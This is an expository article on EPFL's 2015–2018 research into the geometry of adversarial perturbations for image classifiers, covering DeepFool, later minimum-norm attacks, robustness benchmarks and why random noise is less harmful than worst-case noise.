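# The geometry of adversarial vulnerability in image classifiers: EPFL's work of 2015 to 2018

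## Image classifiers, decision boundaries and the question EPFL took up

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "school bus" or "ostrich". Since about 2012 the most accurate classifiers have been deep neural networks, which are functions with many layers. An algorithm adjusts their numerical settings using large collections of labelled images. Much of the research uses three collections: MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes).

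An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to alter the classifier's label, and can be too faint for a person to notice. Between 2015 and 2018, a signal processing laboratory at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, studied these perturbations geometrically. Its members wanted to know how far an image lies from the nearest point where the label changes, and what shape the decision boundary has there.

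### Images as points, classes as regions

A digital image is a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel, or three (red, green and blue) if the image is in colour. The length of the list is the input dimension, d. An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 values, a CIFAR-10 image 3,072, and a standard ImageNet input about 150,000. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, the d numbers in an image fix a point in a space of d dimensions, and changing the image moves that point.

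For each point x, the classifier computes one score per class, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, and outputs the class with the highest score. The scores divide the space into regions, one for each class. The decision boundary is the set of points where two classes tie for the highest score. A region could in principle consist of many scattered pieces. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues were early to examine empirically whether it does, in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), and *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) pursues the question further.

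Researchers commonly use two norms to measure how small a perturbation is. The L2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The two can differ widely. For an ImageNet input with values from 0 to 255, raising one value by 200 gives a perturbation of size 200 in both norms. Raising every value by 10 gives an L-infinity norm of 10 but an L2 norm of about 3,900, although the picture only becomes slightly brighter. For comparison, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, put the average ImageNet validation image at about 50,000 in L2 and 250 in L-infinity. Both norms only approximate how visible a change is to a person, and they work best when their values are very small.

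With a norm in hand, the central definition of the EPFL work is short. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define the minimal adversarial perturbation at an image x as the solution r of

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to k(x + r) ≠ k(x),

where k(x) is the label the classifier gives to x. The length of this shortest r is the distance from x to the decision boundary, and the EPFL papers call it the robustness of the classifier at x. Averaging it over many images gives a figure for the classifier as a whole; in the DeepFool paper the authors first divide each distance by the norm of the image, so that they can compare datasets.

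The direction of r also shows how the boundary is oriented. Where the boundary is smooth, the shortest path from a point to the boundary meets it at a right angle. If the path met it at a slant, a small step along the boundary would lead to a nearer point. The minimal perturbation therefore points along the normal vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary at the point where the path meets it. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017) point out in *The Robustness of Deep Networks* that this holds for the L2 norm specifically, which is one reason the group worked mostly in L2.

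The boundary's curvature, which measures how sharply it bends, also matters. A circle of radius 10 has curvature 1/10, a circle of radius 1,000 has curvature 1/1,000, and a straight line has curvature 0. When a sign is useful, curvature is positive if the boundary bends towards the image and negative if it bends away.

These definitions don't refer to the image's true class. A classifier that assigns every image the same label has no decision boundary, so its robustness is unlimited, but its accuracy is poor. The worrying case is high accuracy with low robustness, and the group's first paper on the subject, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), gives a toy example of it. The paper considers small square images that contain a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also made slightly brighter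 in the vertical images and slightly darker in the horizontal ones.

Suppose the images are 5 × 5, the line stands out from its background by 1, and the tint is 0.02. The pixels of a vertical image add up to 5.5 and those of a horizontal image to 4.5. A classifier that sums the pixels and compares the total with 5 never makes a mistake, but its decisions depend on the tint and not on the direction of the line. Subtracting 0.02 from every pixel of a vertical image lowers the total to 5, which is on the decision boundary. That perturbation has an L-infinity norm of 0.02 and an L2 norm of 0.1, and it leaves the vertical line as plain as before.

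### The discovery, and the puzzle about noise

The research began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues at Google, New York University, the University of Montreal and Facebook. Few people would have questioned the assumption they tested, that a tiny change to a picture should not alter the answer of a network that recognises the object well. For a given image, they picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest perturbation that would produce it while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. Finding the exact solution is impractical for a neural network, so they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's loss (its error measured against the wrong label), adjusting the weight until the wrong label appeared.

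The search succeeded for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They altered photographs that AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network, had classified correctly, and it then labelled them as ostriches. The root-mean-square distortion per pixel value averaged 0.0065 over 64 examples, less than two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. The clearest comparison in the paper uses a small network with two hidden layers, trained on half of the MNIST training images. The network misclassified 2% of the test digits. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.06, drawn independently for each pixel, raised the error to 2.2%. Adversarial perturbations of almost the same size, 0.062, raised it to 100%. Another demonstration used noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times the adversarial distortion. The digits became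 hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly.

The contrast was stark, but these noise figures came from small, non-convolutional networks on handwritten digits, so they were weak evidence about large classifiers of photographs.

Szegedy and colleagues found evidence that adversarial perturbations exploit more than the training accidents of one particular network. They took the perturbations computed for their small network, enlarged them to a size of 0.1, and fed the altered digits to other networks. A network of a different shape, trained on the same half of the data, misclassified 98% of them. One with the original shape, trained on the other half, misclassified 43%. Gaussian noise of the same size left both error rates below 3%. The problem did not require depth either, since a linear classifier with no hidden layers failed completely at an average distortion of 0.062.

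To explain why a network can withstand heavy noise but fail under a tiny perturbation of the right kind, Szegedy and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of very low probability. The pockets would be scattered so densely that one lies near almost every image, as the rational numbers lie near every real number, yet random sampling would hardly ever hit one. This fits the observations, but it gives no way to calculate how much noise a network should tolerate, and Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how often such examples occur. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the vulnerability to the networks' largely linear behaviour instead.

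Adversarial examples show that the decision boundary passes very close to natural images. Random noise is less damaging than the worst perturbation, so the boundary must be close in some directions and far away in most others. A nearly flat boundary has this property, as do many more complicated surfaces. Researchers can try to determine, by proof and measurement, which kind of surface a trained network produces and how much protection from noise it gives.

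### The laboratory in Lausanne

Fawzi and colleagues opened their 2015 paper with questions that follow from this. They asked what causes the instability, whether only deep networks suffer from it, and whether it is inherent or better training could remove it. They also asked whether one can quantify the difference between random and adversarial noise.

Pascal Frossard leads Signal Processing Laboratory 4 (LTS4) in EPFL's Institute of Electrical Engineering. He worked on media coding at IBM's Watson research centre in New York before joining the EPFL faculty in 2003. Two of his doctoral students did much of the work. Alhussein Fawzi completed his doctorate at EPFL in 2016 and moved to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) as a postdoctoral researcher. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli came from Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran, took a master's degree at EPFL in 2014 and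 was still a doctoral student there in late 2017. Omar Fawzi of the École Normale Supérieure in Lyon was a co-author from the first paper on, and Stefano Soatto of UCLA joined for the 2017 work. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), lists Google addresses for Alhussein Fawzi and a new co-author, Jonathan Uesato.

The papers acknowledge modest funding. The Hasler Foundation, a Swiss body, supported the DeepFool paper through a project called CORA. It also supported *Robustness of classifiers*, the paper on noise by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016). The chip maker NVIDIA donated a graphics processor, which the group used for the noise paper and the work on universal perturbations. Alhussein Fawzi held IBM doctoral fellowships in 2013 and 2015. The first paper lists no funder.

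The group probably turned to geometry out of professional habit. Signal processing treats a sound or an image as a vector. Engineers measure an error by its length, separate a signal from noise by projecting both onto chosen directions, and ask how much disturbance a system can bear before its output changes. The laboratory's profile on the *DeepFool* page of EPFL's Center for Digital Trust (C4DT) places the group between signal processing, machine learning and applied mathematics. Frossard and Alhussein Fawzi also took this approach to a related problem in 2015. Their method, Manitest, used rotations, shifts and changes of scale instead of pixel noise, and measured how far one must transform an image, along the surface formed by all its transformed versions, before the classifier makes a mistake.

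The framing was also practical. A network of that period had millions of parameters, few of which meant anything to a human reader. One can estimate the distance to its boundary and the direction of the normal vector from the scores and their gradients (their rates of change as the pixels vary), without interpreting any of those parameters. Perturbations can therefore be used to study the boundary as well as to attack the classifier. In *Robustness of classifiers*, a talk at Google's Zurich office in January 2017, Frossard (2017) gave understanding as the first aim and better design, followed by a question mark, as the second.

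The main papers appeared in this order. Preprints often preceded formal publication by months, and in one case by two and a half years.

- Preprint February 2015, journal *Machine Learning* August 2017: *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, on upper limits to robustness.
- Preprint November 2015, computer vision conference CVPR June 2016: *DeepFool*, on estimating the distance to the boundary.
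- Preprint August 2016, machine learning conference NIPS December 2016: *Robustness of classifiers: from adversarial to random noise*, on the gap between random and worst-case noise.
- Preprint October 2016, CVPR 2017: *Universal adversarial perturbations*, on single perturbations that change the labels of most images.
- Preprint May 2017: *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, on the connectedness of regions and the curvature of their boundaries.
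- Preprint May 2017: *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, on curvature as the reason such perturbations exist.
- *IEEE Signal Processing Magazine*, November 2017: *The Robustness of Deep Networks*, the group's own review of the field.
- Preprint November 2018: *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, on training networks for lower curvature.

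## DeepFool: measuring the smallest change that fools a classifier

The minimal adversarial perturbation is hard to compute because no simple formula gives the nearest point at which two of a deep network's scores tie. Szegedy and colleagues had approximated it with a numerical search that took seconds for a single small image, which was too slow for measuring a large network on thousands of photographs. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues released in November 2015, replaces that search with a short geometric calculation. The algorithm treats the network as linear, calculates where the boundary would then lie, moves the image there, and repeats until the label changes.

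### From a flat boundary to a curved one

Take a classifier with two classes and a single score f(x), which chooses one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of points where f(x) = 0. If f is linear, it has the form f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel value and b is a constant. The boundary is then a hyperplane, the counterpart in d dimensions of a straight line on a map, and w is perpendicular to it. The shortest way from an image x₀ to the hyperplane runs along w, so the minimal perturbation is

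r = −(f(x₀) / ‖w‖₂²) w,

and its length is |f(x₀)| / ‖w‖₂. The score by itself is not a distance, since a score of 20 is close to the boundary if f changes quickly and far from it if f changes slowly. Dividing by the length of w makes the conversion.

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, x and y, and its score is f = 3x + 4y − 5. At the point (3, 4), the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The weight vector w = (3, 4) has length 5, so the boundary is 20/5 = 4 away. The perturbation is −(20/25) × (3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), which moves the image to (0.6, 0.8), where the score is 0.

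In a deep network, the effective weights depend on the input x, so the gradient ∇f(x) replaces w. DeepFool starts at the image and repeats the following steps.

1. Compute the score f and its gradient at the current point xᵢ.
2. Replace f by the linear function that has the same score and the same gradient there.
3. Move to the nearest point where this linear function is zero, by the step rᵢ = −(f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂²) ∇f(xᵢ).
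4. Stop if the sign of f has changed. Otherwise begin again from the new point.

The perturbation is the sum of all the steps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues usually needed fewer than three steps in their experiments. Because the steps can converge to the boundary without crossing it, the algorithm then multiplies the total by 1.02. In the example above, this overshoot lengthens the perturbation from 4 to 4.08 and lowers the score from 0 to −0.4, which changes the label.

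Each DeepFool step is a version of Newton's method, the standard way of finding where a function equals zero. For a function of one variable, Newton's method follows the tangent to the axis, moving from x to x − f(x)/f′(x), and DeepFool's formula reduces to the same step. With many pixel values, the linear approximation is zero at infinitely many points, and DeepFool moves to the closest one. Numerical analysts call this the normal flow method. One can also read it as gradient descent with a step size set by the formula, so the user doesn't have to tune it.

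Newton's method does not necessarily find the nearest zero, though. For example, if f(x) = 4 − x² and the starting point is x = 1, the score is 3 and the slope is −2. The first step is therefore 3/2 = 1.5 and leads to x = 2.5, where the score is −2.25. Because the sign has changed, DeepFool stops and returns 1.5 (before the overshoot is applied), although the boundary is at x = 2, a distance of only 1. The tangent puts the boundary too far away because the score falls faster beyond the starting point. Another Newton step would have come back to about 2.05, but DeepFool stops at the first change of label.

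In more than one dimension, the direction can also be wrong. Each step follows the gradient at the current point, so the sum of the steps may not be perpendicular to the boundary where they cross it, as a minimal perturbation must be. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues stated that the algorithm is greedy and may miss the optimum, but relied on the observation that its perturbations were very small in practice. DeepFool does provide an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. If a perturbation of length 1.5 changes the label, the boundary is at most 1.5 away.

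Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) later proved in *SuperDeepFool* that, for two classes, DeepFool's steps reach the boundary if some boundary point lies close enough to the image and the gradient in the surrounding ball neither becomes too small nor changes too quickly. The theorem does not establish how far the point the steps reach is from the boundary point nearest the image.

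### Many classes and other norms

A classifier with many classes changes its label when the score of any other class overtakes that of the current one. For each other class k, DeepFool estimates the distance to class k by dividing the gap between the two classes' scores by the length of the difference between the scores' gradients. The algorithm then picks the class with the smallest estimated distance and moves the image towards it.

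Suppose one class trails the predicted class by 2 in score and its gradient difference has length 1, while another trails by 3 and its gradient difference has length 3. The estimated distances are 2/1 = 2 and 3/3 = 1. The second class is nearer, even though its score is further behind, because its gap closes three times as fast, so an attack that always aimed at the class with the second-highest score would choose the farther one.

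For a linear classifier this rule is exact. The region of the current class is a polyhedron, a body with flat faces, and the minimal perturbation leads to the nearest face. For a network, DeepFool approximates the region with a new polyhedron at every step. It needs a gradient for each class it considers, which takes a lot of computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The version in CleverHans, a widely used software library, therefore lets the user limit the number of classes. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) describe the library in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*.

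The same reasoning works in other norms. To minimise an Lp norm, DeepFool divides the gap by the Lq norm of the gradient difference, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For the L-infinity norm, the divisor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient difference, and every pixel value moves by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its entry in the gradient difference. In the example with f = 3x + 4y − 5, both coordinates fall by 20/7, or about 2.86. This is smaller than the L2 solution's largest change of 3.2, but the Euclidean length rises from 4 to 4.04.

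### The measurements of 2015

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the search of Szegedy and colleagues and with the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had introduced a year earlier. The fast gradient sign method takes the gradient of the training loss J, which measures how wrong the network's answer is, and shifts every pixel value by the same amount ε in whichever direction increases the loss:

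x′ = x + ε sign(∇J(x)).

This requires a single gradient computation. The user has to choose ε, and a larger value fools the network more often but makes the change to the image easier to see. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had no rule for choosing ε, so they took the smallest value that made the network misclassify 90% of the test images. They noticed that on some datasets no ε, however large, fooled the network on every image.

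They tested six networks. A small LeNet-type convolutional network and a fully connected network classify MNIST digits. A larger LeNet and Network in Network (NIN) classify CIFAR-10 images. The pre-trained CaffeNet and GoogLeNet classify ImageNet photographs. The perturbation sizes below are average L2 lengths divided by the norm of the image, and the times are for one image.

| Network | Test error | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Szegedy and colleagues |
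|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | not measured |
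| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | not measured |

The first four networks ran on a 2015 laptop and the two ImageNet networks on a modest graphics card.

The ImageNet rows were the first measurements of this kind on networks of that size. A perturbation 0.002 to 0.003 times as long as the image was enough to change the label. If a typical ImageNet image has a norm of 50,000, GoogLeNet's figure corresponds to a length of about 95. Spread over 150,000 pixel values, that is a root-mean-square change of about a quarter of a brightness level on the 0 to 255 scale. Saving the picture with whole-number brightness values would erase much of such a perturbation, and Papernot and colleagues note that some perturbations are too faint for an 8-bit image to record. The figures therefore describe the network's geometry better than they describe a usable attack.

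DeepFool's wide margin over the fast gradient sign method is partly due to how the comparison was set up. The fast gradient sign method used one ε for all images, which had to be large enough to fool the more resistant ones, whereas DeepFool fitted a perturbation length to each image. The fast gradient sign method is also designed for the L-infinity norm, but the table uses L2. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeated the MNIST and CIFAR-10 comparison in L-infinity, DeepFool's perturbations were still smaller, but by a factor of 2 to 3 rather than 3.5 to 5.

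The comparison with the method of Szegedy and colleagues is more informative, because that method also looks for the smallest perturbation of each image. The perturbations it found were 4% to 30% larger than DeepFool's, and it took at least thirty times as long. Two different search methods gave similar distances on the small networks, but there was no such comparison for the ImageNet figures.

### Stronger searches for the minimum

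A better search soon appeared. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credited DeepFool with efficiency and with closer adversarial examples than the original search, but they wanted the most accurate attack and accepted a high cost. Their L2 attack picks a target class t and minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x + δ) − Zₜ(x + δ), 0),

where δ is the perturbation and the Z are the network's scores. The second term measures how far the target class trails the best other class, and it drops to zero once the target leads. The constant c balances the two terms, and a binary search looks for the smallest c that still produces the target label. A change of variables keeps the pixel values in their valid range, and several random starting points reduce the risk of stopping at a poor local solution. Carlini and Wagner also rounded the result to whole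 brightness levels and repaired it where necessary, a complication that most earlier work had ignored.

Carlini and Wagner's attacks differ from DeepFool mainly in that they keep optimising after the label has changed, to shrink the perturbation further. On ordinary networks, they produced less distortion than the best earlier attacks in every comparison. They also succeeded every time against defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first and had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner concluded that an upper bound on robustness is of little use if it comes from an attack that often fails.

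Several later attacks search for the same minimum with less computation. DDN (decoupled direction and norm) uses the gradient only for its direction and sets the size of the perturbation separately, by projecting it onto a sphere around the image. FMN (fast minimum-norm) extends this to other norms. It shrinks the sphere after each success and enlarges it after each failure. FAB (fast adaptive boundary) keeps DeepFool's linear approximation but adds projections that hold the search near the boundary while reducing the distance from the original image. ALMA applies the augmented Lagrangian method, a general technique for constrained optimisation.

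SuperDeepFool is DeepFool's closest descendant, and DeepFool's first author helped to develop it. A minimal perturbation should end on the boundary and meet it at a right angle, so Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues first checked whether DeepFool's perturbations did both. On a CIFAR-10 network, the perturbations typically still worked after being shrunk by nearly 10%, which meant they had overshot the boundary. The angles were worse, because the cosine between the perturbation and the normal vector, which should be 1, averaged 0.89 for a small LeNet but only 0.14 (an angle of about 82 degrees) for ResNet-18 and 0.21 for WRN-28-10, two deeper networks.

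SuperDeepFool corrects this with one additional operation. It runs DeepFool until the label changes and computes the normal vector at the point reached. It then goes back to the original image and keeps only the part of the perturbation along this vector. If the shortened perturbation no longer changes the label, the procedure starts again from the resulting image. The table below gives the median L2 size of the perturbations that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues obtained, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and the average number of gradient computations per image in brackets.

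| Attack | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, adversarially trained ResNet-50 | MNIST, robust network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) | 5.31 (43) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) | fooled under 5% of images |
| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.10 (1,000) | 1.46 (1,000) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) | 3.34 (10,000) |
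| FMN | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.82 (1,000) | 1.34 (1,000) |
| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.10 (100) | 0.85 (100) | 1.26 (1,000) |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) | 1.37 (52) |

DeepFool still needs the least computation, but its distances are about three times too long on the two ordinary networks and about four times too long on the robust MNIST network. The true minimum distances may be smaller than any in the table, since every figure there is an upper bound.

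*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), an outside comparison, supports the same conclusion. It tested 102 attack implementations, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. The reference for each image was the smallest perturbation that any attack had produced, and an attack that always matched it would score 100%. Averaged over five CIFAR-10 networks, DDN had the best L2 score, 92.9%. DeepFool scored 40.6% in one software library and 32.3% in another, both among the five worst results. In L-infinity it scored 46.8%, against 97.6% for the leader, APGD.

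DeepFool's scores varied widely between networks. On an undefended network it scored 67%, and the laboratory's original code needed only 28 passes, whereas DDN scored 98% with about 2,000. On three defended networks DeepFool scored about 58%, 50% and 27%. On the fifth network, whose defence makes the gradients uninformative, it scored about 1%. FAB, which also relies on linear approximation, did no better there, although APGD reached more than 90%. A linear approximation depends on the gradient, so DeepFool is weakest on networks that appear robust only because their gradients are uninformative.

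### Testing the gains from training

These errors matter for the second half of the DeepFool paper, in which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the algorithm to make networks more robust. They trained the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more passes through the data, at half the learning rate. They trained one copy of each network only on images perturbed by DeepFool, another only on images perturbed by the fast gradient sign method, and a third on the original images.

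Training on DeepFool's examples raised the average distance to the boundary by 50% on the MNIST networks and by about 40% on NIN. The test error fell slightly for all four networks, for example from 22.6% to 20.0% for the CIFAR-10 LeNet. Training on fast gradient sign examples increased the test error, from 1% to 4.4% for the MNIST LeNet and from 11.5% to 21.2% for NIN. It also sometimes reduced robustness.

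Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the fast gradient sign perturbations were too large. To test this, they multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by 2 and by 3 before training, and the resulting networks were less robust. They also showed a handwritten 1 that looks increasingly like a real 7 as the perturbation grows. Training a network to label such an image a 1 teaches it a false label. The experiment supports their explanation but does not show that the fast gradient sign method is useless for training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had included the method's examples in a modified loss function instead of training on them alone, and their error on MNIST fell from 0.94% to 0.84%.

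The paper's warning about measurement comes from one further experiment. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained NIN on fast gradient sign examples at a tenth of the usual learning rate and tracked its robustness with both DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool showed a drop in robustness after the first pass through the data and a small improvement later, while the fast gradient sign method showed no drop and a much larger improvement. Using only the cruder fast gradient sign method would have overstated the benefit of the training. Papernot and colleagues later gave the same reason for building a standard library, since a good result may indicate a robust model or merely a weak attack.

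The warning also applies to DeepFool. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the gains of 40% to 50% with the same algorithm that had produced the training examples. A network may do well on such a test because its boundary has moved further from the images, or because its gradients have changed so that DeepFool misses a boundary that is still close. The later comparisons show that the second possibility is serious. In the table above, DeepFool's median is 1.7 times the smallest known value on one network and 4.2 times on another, a larger variation than a gain of 50%.

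Some evidence supports the original result. The 2015 networks were small, and DeepFool performs well on small networks. Its perturbations met the decision boundary at close to a right angle on LeNet, and its distances before the extra training agreed with those from the search of Szegedy and colleagues. The improvement is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain because the paper does not report a second strong attack on the retrained networks.

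Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues used a better design for their training experiment. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on SuperDeepFool's examples and used five attacks to compare it with a network that other researchers had trained on DDN's. The apparent benefit depended heavily on the attack. FMN gave both networks a median distance of 1.43, whereas ALMA gave 1.06 for the new network and 0.71 for the old one. Each attack gives an upper bound on the true minimum distance, so the best estimates are the smallest values, 1.01 for the new network and 0.71 for the old one, an advantage of about 40%.

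### From distances to fixed budgets

While these attacks were improving, most evaluations of defences came to use fixed-budget attacks instead. A minimum-norm attack such as DeepFool searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, whereas a fixed-budget attack searches for any perturbation of size at most ε that causes an error. Fixed-budget tests measure robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under attack.

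The basic iterative method strengthens the fast gradient sign method by taking many small steps and pulling the image back whenever it moves more than ε from the original. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this from several random starting points. The usual standard today is AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks. Three use the network's gradients, and one uses only its outputs. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. The public ranking RobustBench uses AutoAttack to compare defences.

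A fixed budget gives each defence a single percentage, which is useful for ranking, and an average distance can hide how robustness varies between images. If one network has half its images at a distance of 0.1 from the boundary and half at 1.9, and another has all its images at 1.0, the average is 1.0 for both. Assuming that both classify every clean image correctly, a budget of 0.5 gives the first network a robust accuracy of 50% and the second 100%. A budget of 1.5 reverses the order, with 50% for the first and 0% for the second. Robust accuracy at every budget can be computed from the minimal distances for all the images, whereas a fixed-budget test gives it at only one budget.

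Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *Adversarial Frontiers* to defend minimum-norm attacks. They examined 20 defended networks on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet. Varying the L2 budget on CIFAR-10 moved 17 networks by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. The problem was milder in L-infinity, the more common norm for benchmarks, where only one pair of curves crossed beyond the standard budget. Their alternative runs several minimum-norm attacks and keeps the shortest perturbation for each image. With 4,000 passes through the network, their L2 combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 networks that they had not used to choose the attacks. AutoAttack needed up to 7,566 passes for a single budget.

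Scionis and colleagues built their combinations from seven attacks, including DDN, FMN and ALMA but not DeepFool. A new minimum-norm version of APGD still uses DeepFool's central formula as a starting point. It estimates the distance to the boundary from the score and the gradient, much as DeepFool does in a single step, and then improves the estimate.

Minimum-norm attacks can also speed up fixed-budget tests. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues replaced the slowest part of AutoAttack with SuperDeepFool and obtained similar robust accuracies up to three times as fast.

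### Uses and variants

DeepFool spread quickly as software. The laboratory released its code with the paper, and the libraries CleverHans, Foolbox, ART and TorchAttacks all added versions. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gave it its own heading as one of five basic attacks. The versions produce different results (40.6% and 32.3% in AttackBench). Like the original, they do not let the user choose which wrong label the classifier assigns, a restriction Papernot and colleagues point out, because the algorithm moves toward whichever class seems nearest.

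Researchers still use DeepFool, often as a component where speed matters more than a small gain in accuracy. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) uses it to push data points towards a decision boundary, with the original overshoot of 0.02, and *TabAttackBench* (2025) includes it among attacks on classifiers of tables instead of images. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses it for defence. After detecting an adversarial example, the method applies DeepFool to push the image back out of the wrong class. The EPFL group also made DeepFool the inner step of its algorithm for universal perturbations.

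DeepFool is harder to defend in its original role as a measuring tool. *QShield* (2026) still recommends it as a valuable way to measure how vulnerable a classifier is to the smallest perturbations. Using it that way was reasonable in 2015, when the alternatives were a single gradient step and a search that took up to a minute. But on the four networks in the SuperDeepFool table, the newer method gave a much tighter bound with only 1.2 to 1.8 times as many gradients. A careful evaluation would also combine several attacks.

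The laboratory also looked for the smallest changes of other kinds that would take an image to the boundary. ManiFool, by Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), made Manitest's measurements of rotations, shifts and changes of scale practical for large networks. It moves the image towards the boundary in small steps, keeping it on the surface formed by its transformed versions. SparseFool, by Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), is designed to alter as few pixels as possible. It uses DeepFool to find a nearby boundary point, replaces the boundary there with a hyperplane, and then changes the pixels that bring the image to that hyperplane fastest, within the valid range of brightness. The method works only if the boundary is nearly flat around the image.

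## Why random noise does less harm than worst-case noise

If the decision boundary is flat, random noise must be about √d times as long as the minimal adversarial perturbation to change the label, where d is the input dimension. For a standard ImageNet input, this factor is about 390.

Fawzi and colleagues proved this square-root law for linear classifiers in a February 2015 paper. In August 2016, in *Robustness of classifiers*, they extended it to slightly curved boundaries and to mixtures of random and worst-case noise. Their theorem requires a far flatter boundary than they could show real networks to have, but experiments have agreed well with the law.

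### A flat boundary

Suppose an image lies at a distance ρ from a flat boundary with unit normal n. If noise moves the image a distance t along a random unit vector v, the image comes closer to the boundary by t(v·n), where v·n is the component of v along the normal. It reaches the boundary when t(v·n) = ρ, so the noise must have length ρ/(v·n).

If we rotate the coordinate axes so that n is one of them, v·n is one of the d coordinates of v. The squares of these coordinates add up to 1, and because v's direction is random, they all have the same average, 1/d. The component along the normal is therefore typically about 1/√d in size, and the noise must have a length of about √d × ρ. The factor √d is 28 for MNIST, 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for an ImageNet input with 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values.

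For GoogLeNet, DeepFool's average distance corresponds to a length of about 95. Multiplying by 388 gives random noise with a length of about 37,000, three quarters that of a typical ImageNet image. This noise would change each pixel value by about 95 brightness levels out of 255. The true figure may be lower because DeepFool overestimates distances, but noise of this kind is plainly visible.

There is no sharp threshold at √d × ρ. In high dimensions, v·n follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√d almost exactly. Noise of length T therefore crosses the boundary with probability

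Φ(−ρ√d / T),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. On ImageNet, noise 388 times as long as the minimal perturbation would change the label 16% of the time. At 167 times the minimal length the figure is 1%, and at 39 times the label practically never changes.

This explains the MNIST comparison by Szegedy and colleagues. Their adversarial perturbations changed each pixel value by 0.062 on average, which makes their length about 0.062 × 28 = 1.7. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 moves a digit along the normal by a random amount with the same standard deviation. A flat boundary at distance 1.7 would be 29 standard deviations away. Even if the true distance were half as large, the noise would practically never reach the boundary. The few extra errors from the noise presumably came from digits already very close to a boundary.

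In their 2015 theorem, Fawzi and colleagues define robustness to random noise as the largest noise length at which at most a share ε of the noise directions change the label. For a linear classifier with d-dimensional inputs and ε = 1%, they proved that this length is between about 0.31√d and 0.69√d times the distance to the boundary. An approximation using the normal distribution gives 0.43√d. They also applied the theorem to their toy images of vertical and horizontal lines, making the tint fainter as the images grew so that the distance to the boundary stayed at 0.1. With 50 × 50 pixels, the classifier could tolerate random noise at least 15 times as long as the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

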